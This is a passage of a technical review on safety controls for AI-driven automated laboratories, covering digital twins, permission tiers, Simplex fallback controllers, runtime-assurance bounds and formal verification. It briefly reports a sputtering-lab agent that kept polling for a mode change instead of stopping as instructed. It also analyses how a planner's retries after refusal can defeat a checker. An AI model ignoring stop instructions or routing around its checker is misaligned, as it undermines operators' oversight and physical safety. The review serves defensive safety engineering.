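The Duke filter evaluates each program by its own operations. This is often adequate for a laser, because a new power setting replaces the old one, but liquid accumulates. Two programs might each add 60 mL to a 100 mL flask, and both would pass a simulation that starts with the flask empty. A digital twin, a simulation of the laboratory kept up to date with its real state, would start the second run with 60 mL already in the flask.

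*Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes VERID, a digital twin that Google built for a liquid-handling robot and its instruments. VERID keeps a continuous record of the position of every plate, the volume in every well and the supply of pipette tips. Before a block of commands runs, VERID copies this record and tries the commands on the copy. It rejects a block that would draw from an empty well, overfill a well or pipette into a plate with its lid on.

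In one task, the agent tried to lower eight pipette tips into a trough at once. The tips spanned at least 72.0 mm and the trough was 71.2 mm long, so the simulator rejected the move. The agent switched to seven tips for mixing and two groups of four for taking samples. A communication failure later interrupted the run on the last of four dyes. Because VERID had kept its record, the agent could continue without repeating the first three.

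VERID's simulator tracks quantities, positions and time, but not how liquids flow. An earlier program, which had to pass the simulator before it ran, was supposed to halve the concentration of a dye at each step of a serial dilution. For three of the four dyes, each step diluted the liquid only 1.4- to 1.5-fold. The pipette tips were at the bottom of the wells, so dense dye collected there and some tips pressed against the floor. At 1.45-fold per step, ten steps would dilute a sample 41-fold instead of 1,024-fold, leaving it about 25 times too concentrated.

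Plate reader measurements showed the error, and an operator found the cause in video from the side of the plate. After the agent raised the tips by 1.5 mm and changed the mixing, each step diluted the dye by a factor of 1.92 to 1.99. The mistake was harmless with dye, but a toxic compound could have ended up 25 times too concentrated without breaking any volume limit. Delley and colleagues write that VERID also checks chemical compatibility, but their case studies used only dye and water.

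### Permission tiers on a sputtering machine

Penkov, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*, gave an agent permission for a type of action instead of for each program. Their machine uses magnetron sputtering, which knocks atoms off a block of material, the target, in a vacuum chamber. The atoms settle on a nearby surface as a thin film. The agent wrote the machine's programs, called recipes, for X-ray mirrors made of 30 pairs of ruthenium and carbon layers. Each pair had to be 6.85 nanometres thick.

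The agent connects to the control software with a key from one of three tiers. A Read key lets it inspect the machine, a Recipe key also lets it upload and start recipes, and a Manual key also lets it command devices directly. In this study, the agent had a Recipe key. The software rechecks the key with every command, so nothing in the agent's prompt can raise its tier.

The machine's existing interlocks apply to both the agent and human operators, because commands from both go through the same part of the control software. If an interlock blocks a button on the operator's panel, it also blocks the equivalent command from the agent. The laboratory therefore does not have to maintain a second set of limits, and staff may discover a faulty interlock during their own work.

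| | Trapped-ion gate | Sputtering machine |
|---|---|---|
| What a permission covers | One exact request, unless a person allows repeats | Every action in the key's tier |
| Check before a new program runs | Simulation of each hardware operation | Validation of the recipe's language |
| Source of the hardware limits | Limits the operator enters for the filter | Interlocks that also apply to operators |

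Interlocks designed for trained operators may leave out rules that those operators already follow. At this laboratory, the operator applied written process rules on the power supply's mode, how quickly the power to a target may rise, film thickness and run length. Another rule required a person's approval before anyone changed a target or tried a new pair of materials. The machine would not necessarily stop a recipe that broke one of these rules.

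#### What the agent made

Penkov and colleagues measured the mirrors with X-ray reflectivity, which gives the layers' thickness from the angles at which they reflect X-rays. They decided beforehand that the average thickness of a pair of layers had to be within 3% of the target. A person entered every measurement used for scoring, and the agent's account could not alter them.

The agent based its first recipe on the laboratory's calibration records. The two mirrors made with it had layer pairs that were 20.5% and 19.6% too thick, mainly because carbon was arriving about 30% faster than the records indicated. The agent changed its deposition times after receiving these measurements, and the error fell to 2.26% in the next mirror and 0.79% in the one after. The result is promising, but it comes from only four scored mirrors, and the team did not deposit the human-written recipe it had planned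 for comparison.

The failures are more informative about safety. The recipe for the two failed mirrors had passed validation without a warning. Another run completed every step on an empty holder because the operator had forgotten the glass and the machine could not detect that it was missing. The ruthenium layer under each mirror was also about 13 nm thick instead of 19.7 nm. None of these events tripped an interlock, since the interlocks protect the machine and do not monitor the film.

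The agent did not always follow its instructions either. When the control software rejected three uploads because it was in local mode, the agent kept checking for a change to remote mode instead of stopping as instructed, but the uploads remained blocked.

#### Confirming that a command worked

The software replies to the agent as soon as it accepts a command, so a successful reply does not show that the command worked. In one case, the software accepted a command for a power supply and then discarded it, leaving the supply off. A command to abort a run also returned before the machine was safe, because a full shutdown took about 30 seconds.

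A lost connection can leave it unclear whether a command ran, so the software that links the agent to the machine repeats only requests to read data. This is a sensible rule for any laboratory, because repeating "add 10 mL" after a lost reply could add 20 mL in total. The agent should read the balance or the level sensor before repeating such a command.

Penkov and colleagues list 16 defects in the software and records, which is unusually candid given that Penkov owns the company that sells the control software. They also note that nobody has deliberately tried to defeat the permission tiers.

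### *Safe-SDL*'s transaction

*Safe-SDL*, the safety architecture from February 2026, combines the checks into a transaction. In a database, a transaction is a group of changes that either all take effect or all fail. The laboratory version has six steps:

1. **Request:** The planner states the change it wants, and the system logs its reasoning.
2. **Lock:** The system reserves the equipment and records the current sensor readings.
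3. **Simulate:** A digital twin works through the change from beginning to end.
4. **Test:** The system compares the simulation with the limits of the safety envelope.
5. **Execute:** The hardware carries out the change, and the system aborts it if the sensor readings depart too far from the simulation.
6. **Confirm:** The system checks that the final state is close enough to the intended one, then releases the lock.

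Simulating the whole change, not just the final state, can reveal dangers such as a vial briefly overshooting its 60 °C target. The lock prevents another program from using the vial between simulation and execution, but a person could still pick it up, so the system should repeat the most important sensor readings just before execution starts.

#### The catalyst example

*Safe-SDL* illustrates this sequence with a chemical reaction. An AI planner proposes adding all of a catalyst at once. The digital twin predicts a temperature spike to 300 °C, so the system rejects the command and requests a slower addition. The planner then proposes adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes, and this plan passes the test and runs safely.

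The paper calls this a "documented intervention" and presents it alongside a description of the UniLabOS platform, but the paper it cites, *UniLabOS*, does not report such an event. *UniLabOS* describes four demonstrations: a liquid-handling workstation, an organic synthesis that made 5.3 grams of product, a facility that makes and tests battery electrolytes, and a device that splits water with electricity. Its account of the synthesis does not mention a rejected command or a dangerous temperature.

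The water-splitting device had a catalyst that needed protection. When dissolved solids in the water rose to 1,965 parts per million, the software switched the device from a constant current of 1,500 mA to a constant voltage of 1.82 V, and the current fell to about 690 mA. The software was responding to a sensor reading during a run, not rejecting a command after simulating it. The simulations in *UniLabOS* cover robot motion and liquid handling, so they would not have predicted a spike to 300 °C.

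*Safe-SDL* does not name the chemicals, the reactor or the date of the catalyst event, so the example is best treated as an illustration unless another source documents it.

The revised plan is also vulnerable to a cooling failure. In the flask reaction, slow addition kept unreacted B from building up. But if all the reagents are already in the reactor, adding a catalyst slowly limits only how fast they react. If the cooling failed after ten minutes, the catalyst already added could keep the reaction going even if the pump stopped. The digital twin should therefore simulate a cooling failure as well as a normal run.

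#### A proposed design and a measured one

Researchers would measure how well a gate works by sending it programs known to be dangerous or harmless and counting how many of each it blocked. *Safe-SDL* recommends recording figures such as the share of safe operations blocked and the time taken to respond to a hazard, but it reports no values for them. It leaves results from real deployments to a later version.

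*UniLabOS* has more practical evidence because its software ran real equipment. When the researchers disconnected the computer at the battery assembly station, for example, the system paused the tasks that depended on that computer while the mixing station continued. The paper also claims that its checks keep execution within safe bounds even if an agent's plan is wrong. But it does not report how many faulty plans were blocked in its four demonstrations, so they don't establish an interception rate. RABIT does have a measured detection rate, which was initially 50%.

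### What rollback can undo

*Safe-SDL* requires "appropriate rollback" when a transaction fails. A database can roll back a change by restoring the old data. *UniLabOS* does the same with its record of the laboratory, restoring the old record and reporting an error if its check on a material's movement fails.

Liquid already added to a flask stays there when the system restores an earlier record. Suppose a pump fails after adding 6 mL of a planned 10 mL. The restored record shows none of that liquid, so if the planner uses it and repeats the command, the flask ends up with 16 mL.

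A safer record would list the added volume as "between 0 and 10 mL" until someone measures it, for example by weighing the flask. Each later check could then use whichever value is more dangerous in that case. To prevent an overflow, the system would assume that the pump had added all 10 mL. Before switching on a heater that must not run dry, it would assume that the pump had added nothing.

How much the laboratory can physically undo depends on the step:

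| Failed step | Possible recovery | What stays changed |
|---|---|---|
| The arm puts a vial in the wrong rack | Move the vial to the right rack | Time the sample spent out of the fridge |
| A heater reaches 75 °C instead of 60 °C | Cool the sample | Any material that decomposed |
| A pump adds too much acid | Slowly add a base | A larger volume, dissolved salt and heat from neutralisation |
| A pump adds reagent B to reagent A | Stop the pump, and keep cooling and stirring | The A and B that have already reacted |

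After chemicals have mixed, rollback can only mean bringing the experiment to a safe state by another route. Someone has to work out that route before the program runs, and the simulation should include it. If there is no acceptable way to recover from a failed addition, the system should not authorise the addition.

The order of steps can also reduce the need for recovery. A program should confirm that the stirrer, the cooling and the receiving flask are ready before it adds the first drop, because until then it can still stop without leaving a half-finished reaction. After a failure, the system should keep the flask locked until a person or a sensor has identified its contents, but the lock must not prevent the cooling pump from running.

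### Letting an agent choose measurements

In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (November 2026), Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues at the University of Toronto avoided most of these problems by letting an agent choose measurements instead of reactions. People prepared 28 small reaction mixtures on a plate to find which of six oxidants, at which of four amounts, produced the most of an organic dye. The agent used an instrument that separates the substances in a sample and identifies them by mass.

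Before the main campaign, a researcher approved its goal, measurement method, injection volume, list of wells and maximum number of injections. The researcher also had to switch on the agent's permission to act. Within those limits, the agent chose the order of the measurements and which ones to repeat, interpreted the data and ranked the oxidants. Ordinary laboratory software kept control of the instrument, its queue, the list of approved methods and the experimental records.

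The agent worked for up to 8 hours and 27 minutes without a message from the researcher. In that time, it submitted 13 wells for measurement and analysed 16 results. It found that potassium permanganate produced the most dye, and that the next three oxidants each produced about 7 to 8% as much. A separate analysis in the instrument maker's software gave similar figures, and three chemists judged the agent's identification of the product to be consistent with the data.

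The agent made 465 tool calls in the main campaign, and the software refused or deferred 12 of them:

| Reason | Number |
|---|---|
| The agent repeated an identical request | 3 |
| The well was already in the queue | 3 |
| The campaign already existed | 2 |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 |
| The researcher had not yet enabled the agent | 1 |
| The instrument's queue was full | 1 |

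These refusals show that the checks worked on real equipment. Most of the refused requests would only have wasted an injection or interfered with other work, so the rate of intercepted dangers was lower than 12 in 465. The agent never submitted an unapproved method, so the experiment gives little evidence about how well that check works. Nobody tested the emergency stop during the campaign.

Anyone who can edit the campaign's record can evidently also change its injection limit without a new approval. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked for every well to be measured and raised the maximum from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so someone wrote the new number directly into the record, outside the approval process. The campaign used exactly 20 injections, so the change made no practical difference.

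The count also left out 12 injections, including 11 that the agent submitted before the campaign began. The omission was harmless here, but a limit on a scarce or dangerous material should cover all of the laboratory's use of it, regardless of campaign.

Because the researcher wanted every well measured, the physical experiment could not show whether the agent chose wells efficiently. Liu and colleagues tested this with a simulated instrument that returned the saved data. When allowed eight or more injections, the agent found the best mixture in every simulated campaign. It typically measured that mixture at about the seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order. However, random order is a weak baseline, and all the data came from one plate.

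The checks control access to the instrument but do not assess chemical hazards. Each well held only 0.2 mL, and people had already prepared the reactions. The team's next step is to let the agent choose which reaction to prepare, but a limit on injections would not stop that reaction from overheating.

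## Handing control to a verified fallback

Approving a program in advance does not cover everything that can happen while it runs. A hose can come loose during an approved addition, or the planner can send a correction that nobody simulated. A safety filter can adjust a command slightly, but sometimes no small adjustment is enough. The laboratory therefore needs a simple, verified fallback controller that takes over when the system can no longer accept the planner's commands.

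The usual design is the Simplex architecture, which came from industrial control in the 1990s. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory that rejected a proven improvement because the last change to its control code had shut the process down. Simplex was meant to let such a factory install new software without stopping work, even if that software was faulty. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) demonstrated it on a machine that deposits thin films for semiconductors. Crenshaw (2008) traces the best-known account to a 2001 paper by Lui Sha, which describes switching between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one. In an AI-driven laboratory, the planner and the programs it writes take the high-performance role.

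Engineers now use the broader term runtime assurance for systems that check and override a controller while it runs. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a case where the unverified controller was a person. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a steep turn, and the F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. An automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Simplex layer for machines that use large AI models, but it is a research agenda without test results.

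### The switching rule

A monitor runs once every control interval, which might be 50 milliseconds:

1. It reads the system's state and the planner's command.
2. It predicts the state one interval later if the hardware carries out that command.
3. It checks whether the fallback could still keep the system within its limits from the predicted state.
4. If so, it passes the command. If not, the fallback takes over immediately.

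In symbols, x is the current state, u is a command, and F is the model that predicts the next state:

x′ = F(x, u_planner)

send u_planner if x′ is in R; otherwise send u_fallback(x)

R is the recoverable set for this fallback. It can be smaller than the full recoverable set, because a more capable controller might recover the system from states that this one cannot.

The rule works because the system never leaves R. If it starts in R, the planner's command either leads to another state in R or fails the check. If the command fails, the fallback takes over from a state in R, where it is known to succeed. Hobbs and colleagues present the rule in this form. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common alternative that checks only the current state. It shrinks R by the furthest the state could move in one interval and switches to the fallback when the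 system leaves the smaller set. This avoids predicting the effect of each command, but it treats every command as the worst possible one.

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee holds only if the monitor and the fallback both run correctly in every control cycle. Neither should therefore depend on the planner's computer, and a separate hardware timer should act if the monitor misses a cycle.

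### Braking in front of a glass door

The arm in the earlier braking example moves at 0.5 m/s towards the boundary 2 cm in front of a fume hood's glass door. Braking at 1 m/s², it needs 0.125 m to stop. R contains the states in which the distance left to the boundary is at least the stopping distance for the current speed. The planner keeps requesting the same speed, and the monitor runs every 0.05 seconds, in which time the arm covers 0.025 m.

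| Distance to the boundary now | Distance after one more interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.160 m | 0.135 m | Pass the command, because 0.135 m is enough to stop |
| 0.135 m | 0.110 m | Brake now |

The arm stops 1 cm before the boundary. If the monitor had checked only the current distance, it would have allowed one more interval at 0.135 m, and the arm would have stopped 1.5 cm past the boundary.

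The planner's command also affects when the fallback takes over. If the planner had commanded the arm to accelerate at 1 m/s² when it was 0.160 m away, the arm would have reached 0.55 m/s with 0.134 m left and needed 0.151 m to stop, so the fallback would have taken over one interval earlier.

R has to be based on the braking that the arm can actually achieve. If the brakes take 0.1 seconds to respond, the arm needs 0.175 m to stop instead of 0.125 m. At the gentler 0.43 m/s² for an open beaker, it needs 0.29 m even if the brakes respond immediately. A monitor that used the figure for an empty arm would switch to the fallback too late.

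### Calculating the recoverable set

The braking formula is simple because the arm moves along one line. For more complicated systems, engineers often calculate a region of attraction, the set of states from which a controller is certain to bring the system to a chosen resting state. They look for a Lyapunov function V, an energy-like quantity that keeps falling while the fallback is in control. If every state with V at or below some value c lies within the limits, a system that starts in one of those states will stay within the limits under the fallback.

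Hobbs and colleagues work through the case of a weight on a damped spring, whose position p and speed v must both stay between −1 and 1. They use:

V = 1.2p² + 0.2pv + 1.1v²

The states with V ≤ 1 form an ellipse that covers about 69% of the permitted square. The fallback could also recover from some states outside the ellipse, but this function cannot be used to prove it.

Reachability analysis usually recovers more of the missing area. It calculates every state the system could pass through after the fallback takes over, allowing for uncertainty in the model. A starting state belongs in R if every possible path from it stays within the limits and ends in a small region already known to be safe, such as a standstill away from obstacles. The calculation is slow, and rounding each step outwards for safety can make the result too cautious.

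The monitor can also simulate the fallback from the predicted state during the run, which makes it easier to account for a heavier load or a centrifuge that someone has moved. However, the simulation must finish before the interval ends, and its errors grow as it looks further ahead.

A larger verified set lets the planner work in more of the available space. Suppose an arm moving at 0.5 m/s can brake at 1 m/s², but the engineer can verify only 0.5 m/s². The fallback would then have to start braking 25 cm before the boundary instead of 12.5 cm. Needless takeovers can also lead users to switch the system off. During development of the F-16's system, one pilot said a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to do so. But the set must not be larger than the evidence supports, because the fallback would then take over in states from which it could not recover.

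### A test on a delivery robot

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, tested a way to enlarge the set without slow calculations during the run. They used a wheeled parcel-delivery robot, not an arm or a laboratory robot, and it had to stay within 1 m of a planned path.

Whether the fallback can recover the robot depends partly on how sharply the path bends, so the researchers calculated a separate recoverable set for each range of curvature beforehand. This took about 100 minutes for each fallback. During the run, the monitor allowed only states that were recoverable for every bend the robot could meet while recovering. On gentle stretches, this allowed more states than a single set covering every possible bend would have.

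They also compared using one fallback with using two. Both followed the path with a simple geometric rule, one at up to 1.0 m/s and the other at up to 1.5 m/s. The slower one could recover from more states, so the system could start with that one and switch to the faster one as the robot approached the path.

In the first simulations, the researchers reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds. The robot stayed within 1 m of the path in all 4,000 runs. With two fallbacks, the main controller kept control until the robot was an average of 0.439 m from the path, a 12% gain over the 0.392 m with the faster fallback alone at the same speed setting. However, the average recovery took slightly longer with two fallbacks, 2.46 seconds instead of 2.34.

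These simulations used the same equations as the safety calculation. On the real robot, predicting only one 50-millisecond interval ahead was not nearly enough. The totals below combine all the fallback arrangements, with the robot driving in circles of three sizes.

| How far the monitor looked ahead | Fallback interventions | Violations of the 1 m limit | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.44 m |
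| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.31 m |
| 0.50 s | 129 | 3 | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.68 m |

Jäger and colleagues attribute the failures to effects missing from their model, and suggest adding wheel slip, motor delays and acceleration limits. The longer prediction is a margin they found by testing, so the original proof does not cover it. Even with no violations in 70 interventions, the true violation rate could be about 4%. All three violations at 0.50 seconds occurred with two fallbacks, when control switched to the faster one during a recovery. A second fallback can therefore create new failures as well as more room to work.

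The researchers then trained a neural network on recordings of a person steering the robot and let it drive. In three runs on an urban route with a 0.6-second prediction, the fallback intervened about once per run and the largest deviation was 0.41 m. In earlier tests, the monitor's decisions took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at most. That is well within the 50-millisecond interval, although the tests do not rule out longer delays.

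### When "stop everything" is unsafe

A delivery robot's fallback can usually end by stopping the robot. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest flying in safe circles instead. Some laboratory equipment also cannot just stop, because its safe state depends on a running fan, pump or stirrer.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, warns that cutting the power may release a load. It recommends a fallback ladder, a ranked series of responses that favours those independent of whatever has failed. The three sequences below are illustrations that a laboratory would have to verify on its own equipment.

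#### An arm holding a volatile liquid

Suppose an arm is carrying an open vial with 20 mL of diethyl ether past a hot plate when the planner crashes. If everything stops, the ether keeps evaporating beside a surface that is still hot, and the hood's fan no longer removes the vapour. The ether can produce about 4.6 litres of vapour, enough to make roughly 240 litres of air flammable.

A better sequence turns off the hot plate and keeps the fan running. The arm then slows gently, follows a stored route to an empty rack away from the hot plate, puts down the vial and caps it. If the route is blocked, the arm moves away from the hot plate if it can and holds the vial in the airflow until someone arrives.

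The planner may propose a fallback route, as long as verified software checks and stores it before the arm picks up a vial. If the planner later fails to produce a safe new route, the system follows the last one that passed the check. Hobbs and colleagues describe this approach for aircraft and other vehicles.

#### A reaction that needs stirring and cooling

In the earlier flask reaction, shutting everything down at the end of the feed would correctly stop the pump, but it would also stop the stirrer and the cooling. The 43% of reagent B still unreacted could then react and heat the flask to about 112 °C.

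The fallback should close the feed valve but keep the stirrer and the cooling jacket running. At 60 °C, the unreacted share takes about 43 minutes to fall from 43% to 5%. Chilling the flask to 40 °C would lower the possible peak temperature by about 20 degrees at first, but the same decline would take nearly three hours. The better choice depends on how long the laboratory can rely on its cooling.

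#### An open incubator

Suppose an arm is placing a plate of cells in a 37 °C incubator when the scheduler fails. If everything stops, the arm blocks the door, and the cells cool, dry out and may become contaminated. If the heater stays on, a sensor near the open door may read low and make the heater overheat the plates beside it.

The fallback should limit the heater's power, put the plate on the nearest free shelf and withdraw the arm along the path it entered by. Once a sensor confirms that the arm is clear, the door can close and normal temperature control can resume. If the arm can't move, the door has to stay open until a person arrives. This may ruin the cells, which is acceptable for a harmless culture. An infectious one would need separate containment that works with the door open.

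#### Loss of communications or power

Each sequence also has to work without the network or the mains supply:

| Equipment | If communications fail | If the mains power fails |
|---|---|---|
| Arm with open vial | The arm's own controller follows the stored route, and the hot plate's controller turns off the heat | Brakes hold the joints, a spring keeps the gripper closed, and a battery runs the hood's fan |
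| Reaction flask | The flask's controller closes the feed valve after five seconds without a message, and keeps stirring and cooling | A spring closes the feed valve, and a battery runs the stirrer and coolant pump for at least 43 minutes |
| Open incubator | The arm withdraws using its own controller, and the door waits for a wired switch that confirms it is clear | A person releases the arm's brakes by hand, moves it out and closes the door |

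In the five seconds before the feed valve closes, the pump adds only about 0.2% of B's full dose. If the battery fails as well, the main remaining protection is the limit on unreacted B, which needs no working equipment.

### Returning control to the planner

If the planner regained control as soon as one of its commands passed the check, it might lose control again at the next interval. This rapid switching, called chatter, wears out motors and could make an arm shake a beaker enough to spill it.

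The usual remedy is to keep the fallback in control until a separate release condition is met. The F-16's system, for example, keeps control until the aircraft is on a course clear of the ground. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) requires the fallback to run long enough to stabilise the system. Jäger and colleagues instead waited until the robot was well inside its recoverable set. They tried three sizes for this inner region and found no systematic difference, but the best size may differ for equipment with noisier sensors.

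*Physical AI* distinguishes removing the immediate hazard from restoring the conditions needed to finish the task. A capped vial of ether may be safe, but if half the ether has evaporated, the original program would produce a useless result. Before the planner resumes, someone should identify the fault, and the system should measure what is in each vessel and use those measurements to simulate the remaining steps again.

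After a crash, the system in *La Agente Óptima* marks every unfinished run as failed and puts the robot into an error state instead of letting it continue. It also stores its count of consecutive failures on disk, so restarting the server cannot erase it. A laboratory could use a similar counter to lock out a planner that keeps triggering the fallback.

Automatic recovery can be reasonable when a person is watching. *NimbRo wins ANA Avatar XPRIZE Immersive Telepresence Competition* (2023) describes a remotely operated robot whose arms restarted automatically after a safety stop unless someone had pressed the emergency stop. The arms then moved gradually to match the operator's current position. A laboratory arm should return to the planner's target just as gradually, but it should not restart automatically while holding an open vial.

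A person may also be able to fix the problem remotely. In *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (2026), an operator used a remotely controlled robot to clean up a simulated chemical spill so that automated work could resume. This could save a trip to the laboratory at night, but the operator can make new mistakes, so the operator's commands should go through the same monitor as the planner's.

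### Replacing the planner

Hobbs and colleagues write that engineers do not need to repeat the safety verification when the main controller changes. This would be useful for laboratories, because AI models change every few months. However, they also say runtime assurance is no substitute for some confidence in the main controller.

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, a draft from September 2026, set out conditions under which the claim holds:

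- **Soundness of the whole set:** Before each decision, the checker produces a set of permitted commands. The probability that this set contains any unsafe command must be small.
- **No bypass:** The planner can reach the hardware only through the checker. If its command is outside the permitted set, the fallback takes over.
- **A certificate from the design stage:** Earlier analysis shows that the permitted commands and the fallback keep the system within its limits, except with a small probability η.

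The probability of a violation during the run is then at most:

Γ + Σε + η

Γ is the probability that the system's true state is ever outside the checker's range of possible states. Each ε is the probability that the checker makes a mistake at one step even though that range contains the true state. The bound holds for any planner, including one that is malicious or swapped in during the run.

The sum can grow so quickly that a checker with a 0.1% chance of error at each step has no useful guarantee after 1,000 steps. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend a fixed calculation that applies the rules exactly, which makes every ε zero. If Γ and η are both 0.1%, the total risk is then at most 0.2%.

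#### How retries defeat a good test

Testing each command separately may not satisfy the first condition. Suppose ten beakers all contain bleach, and a vision system has a 5% chance of mistaking each one for empty. The planner wants to pour acid into an empty beaker, and whenever the checker refuses one beaker, it tries the next. If the errors are independent, the probability that the checker eventually approves a dangerous pour is:

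1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40

If the vision system has a 5% chance of error on each beaker and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error across 50 beakers is 92%. The planner doesn't need to be malicious to encounter one, because trying another option after a refusal is normal behaviour. If the vision system made the same error on every beaker, retries would not raise the risk above 5%. In the worst case, when no two errors coincide, ten attempts would raise it to 50%.

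The laboratory can fix this by setting one error limit for all the beakers together. If the chance of error for each beaker is at most 0.5%, the chance of at least one error among ten is at most 5%, whether or not the errors are independent. The checker must also ignore the planner's own safety assessments, because a rule that skipped the check whenever the planner reported high confidence would let the planner bypass the checker.

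#### What the sensors cannot distinguish

The basic switching rule assumes that the monitor has the true state, which it often lacks in a laboratory. Veeramani and colleagues note that, while driving, laboratory robots cannot detect small hazards such as vials and spills with their laser scanners and force sensors.

When several states fit the readings, the monitor should pass a command only if it is safe in all of them. Wan and colleagues show that this caution has an unavoidable cost. Suppose a beaker might contain either water or bleach, and pouring acid into it is acceptable only if it contains water. Their result is:

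α + β + δ ≥ 1

Here α is the highest acceptable probability of permitting an unsafe command when the beaker contains bleach, and β is the probability of refusing the pour when it contains water. δ measures how well the sensors separate the two cases, from 0 for identical readings to 1 for readings that never overlap. If the only sensors are a camera and a balance, and the two liquids are clear and weigh the same, δ might be 0. A laboratory that wanted α to be 1% would then have to refuse at least 99% of the harmless pours. A chemical sensor that raised δ to 0.9 would lower that minimum to 9%.

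Taking more readings with the same camera and balance would not help if both liquids always gave the same readings. The laboratory could keep bleach out of that hood, or use a new beaker, which is safe whatever the old one contains. Otherwise, the fallback has to take over, and it must also be safe whichever liquid is in the beaker.

#### Limits of the claim

The paper includes no experiments, and its proof covers only a single checker that controls every route to the hardware. A laboratory where each device has its own checker would need a further argument, because two commands that are safe separately can be dangerous together.

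The condition on η is also harder to meet than it may appear, because it must hold even for a planner that triggers the fallback constantly. As with the temperature limit discussed earlier, triggering the fallback more often leads to more failures, such as vials dropped while the arm puts them away in an emergency. The laboratory should therefore measure how often the fallback takes over after any change to the planner, even if the checker stays the same.

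Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how a system moves, so the original Simplex design may no longer work. If wear reduces the arm's braking from 1 m/s² to 0.8 m/s², the arm needs 0.156 m to stop from 0.5 m/s, and the old limit of 0.125 m is no longer safe with any planner.

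## Testing and validating the controller and its envelope

Before a laboratory relies on a safety envelope, it has to check that the limits are right, that the controller enforces them, and that the installed hardware responds in time. An arm with worn brakes, for example, can stop too late even if its monitor applies the limit correctly.

Suppose an arm loads vials of ethanol into a heated metal block, and the liquid has to stay at or below 77 °C. The controller accepts target temperatures up to 70 °C, and an independent trip with its own sensor cuts the heater's power at 74 °C. These limits are too high if the vials contain acetone, which boils at 56 °C. The controller fails to enforce its limit if it checks the first target in a program but not later changes. The trip acts too late if the block stores enough heat to carry the liquid past 77 °C after the power is off.

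No single method can find all of these problems:

| Method | What it mainly tests | Use on the heated block | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis | Whether the limits are right | Calculate the hottest possible liquid from sensor error and overshoot | An effect that nobody included |
| Formal verification | Whether the control logic enforces the limits | Prove that no sequence of commands sets a target above 70 °C | Faults in sensors, wiring and anything else outside the model |
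| Simulation | The logic, and the limits if the model is accurate | Run thousands of heating programs overnight | Errors in the model |
| Hardware-in-the-loop test | Whether the real controller responds correctly and quickly | Connect the controller to a computer that imitates the block's signals | A stuck relay or a slow heater |
| Low-cost mock-up | The order of steps, and rough positions | Use a cardboard door and empty vials | The heat, speed and force of the real equipment |
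| Supervised run | All three, under ordinary conditions | Heat water, then ethanol, with a person at the stop button | Rare faults |

Cheap tests should come first. RABIT's developers found many of its gaps on a testbed of cardboard and toys, where mistakes did little damage. Simulations are also cheap, but they can be badly misleading. Jäger and colleagues' delivery robot never exceeded its limit in simulation but often did on real hardware. Zheng and colleagues recommend using test failures to correct the formal model, and using the model's constraints to choose further tests.

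### Formal verification in Safe-ROS

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model of a system has a stated property for every input the model allows. A proof can cover every temperature and every order of commands, whereas testing the block at 71 °C covers only that temperature.

*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) describes a wheeled robot that inspects nuclear sites. Ordinary navigation software drives the robot using ROS, a widely used system for passing messages between robot programs. A separate safety agent reads a laser scanner and orders a stop if anything is within 5 cm. A small program called the interceptor sits between the navigation software and the motors. It normally forwards each speed command, but after a stop order it sends a speed of zero instead.

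The team wrote the safety requirement as:

G (too_close → F stopped)

G means "always" and F means "eventually", so the formula requires the robot to eventually stop whenever it is too close to something. To check the agent, the team replaced the scanner with true-or-false beliefs and used a model checker, a program that explores every sequence of events in a model. The check confirmed that whenever the agent believes it is too close, it eventually believes it has stopped.

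The team also wrote a simplified interceptor in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover. Dafny proved that the interceptor outputs zero speed while a stop request is active and otherwise forwards commands unchanged.

These proofs cover less than the formula might suggest. The agent's only rule is to send the stop order and then record that the robot has stopped. It doesn't measure the wheels, so a robot with a jammed motor drive would also satisfy the property. The paper's printed code for the model checker's environment generates "stopped" at random but never generates "too close". If the full version has the same omission, the property is true only because its condition never arises. A laboratory should confirm that the dangerous condition can occur in its model.

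"Eventually" also sets no deadline, because the model checker cannot handle explicit times. *Safe-SDL* describes the Safe-ROS requirement as a stop within a specified time, but the team did not prove any time limit. The difference matters at 5 cm, because a robot moving at 0.3 m/s and braking at 1 m/s² needs 4.5 cm to stop. A message delay of 17 milliseconds would use up the remaining half centimetre.

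The interceptor model also differs from the robot, at least in how a stop ends. According to the paper, the robot resumes normal driving when no new stop orders arrive. In the Dafny model, the stop stays active until a message cancels it, so the proof does not cover how the robot restarts.

Benjumea and colleagues then tested the system in a simulated nuclear store and a laboratory. The robot had to visit three inspection points and return. In simulation, the agent stopped the robot so often that the team had to adjust the navigation software. In the laboratory, the researchers moved cones and barrels away from their mapped positions, sometimes while the robot was driving. The robot stopped every time it detected an obstacle within the threshold, but the paper does not report the number of runs, stopping distances or response times.

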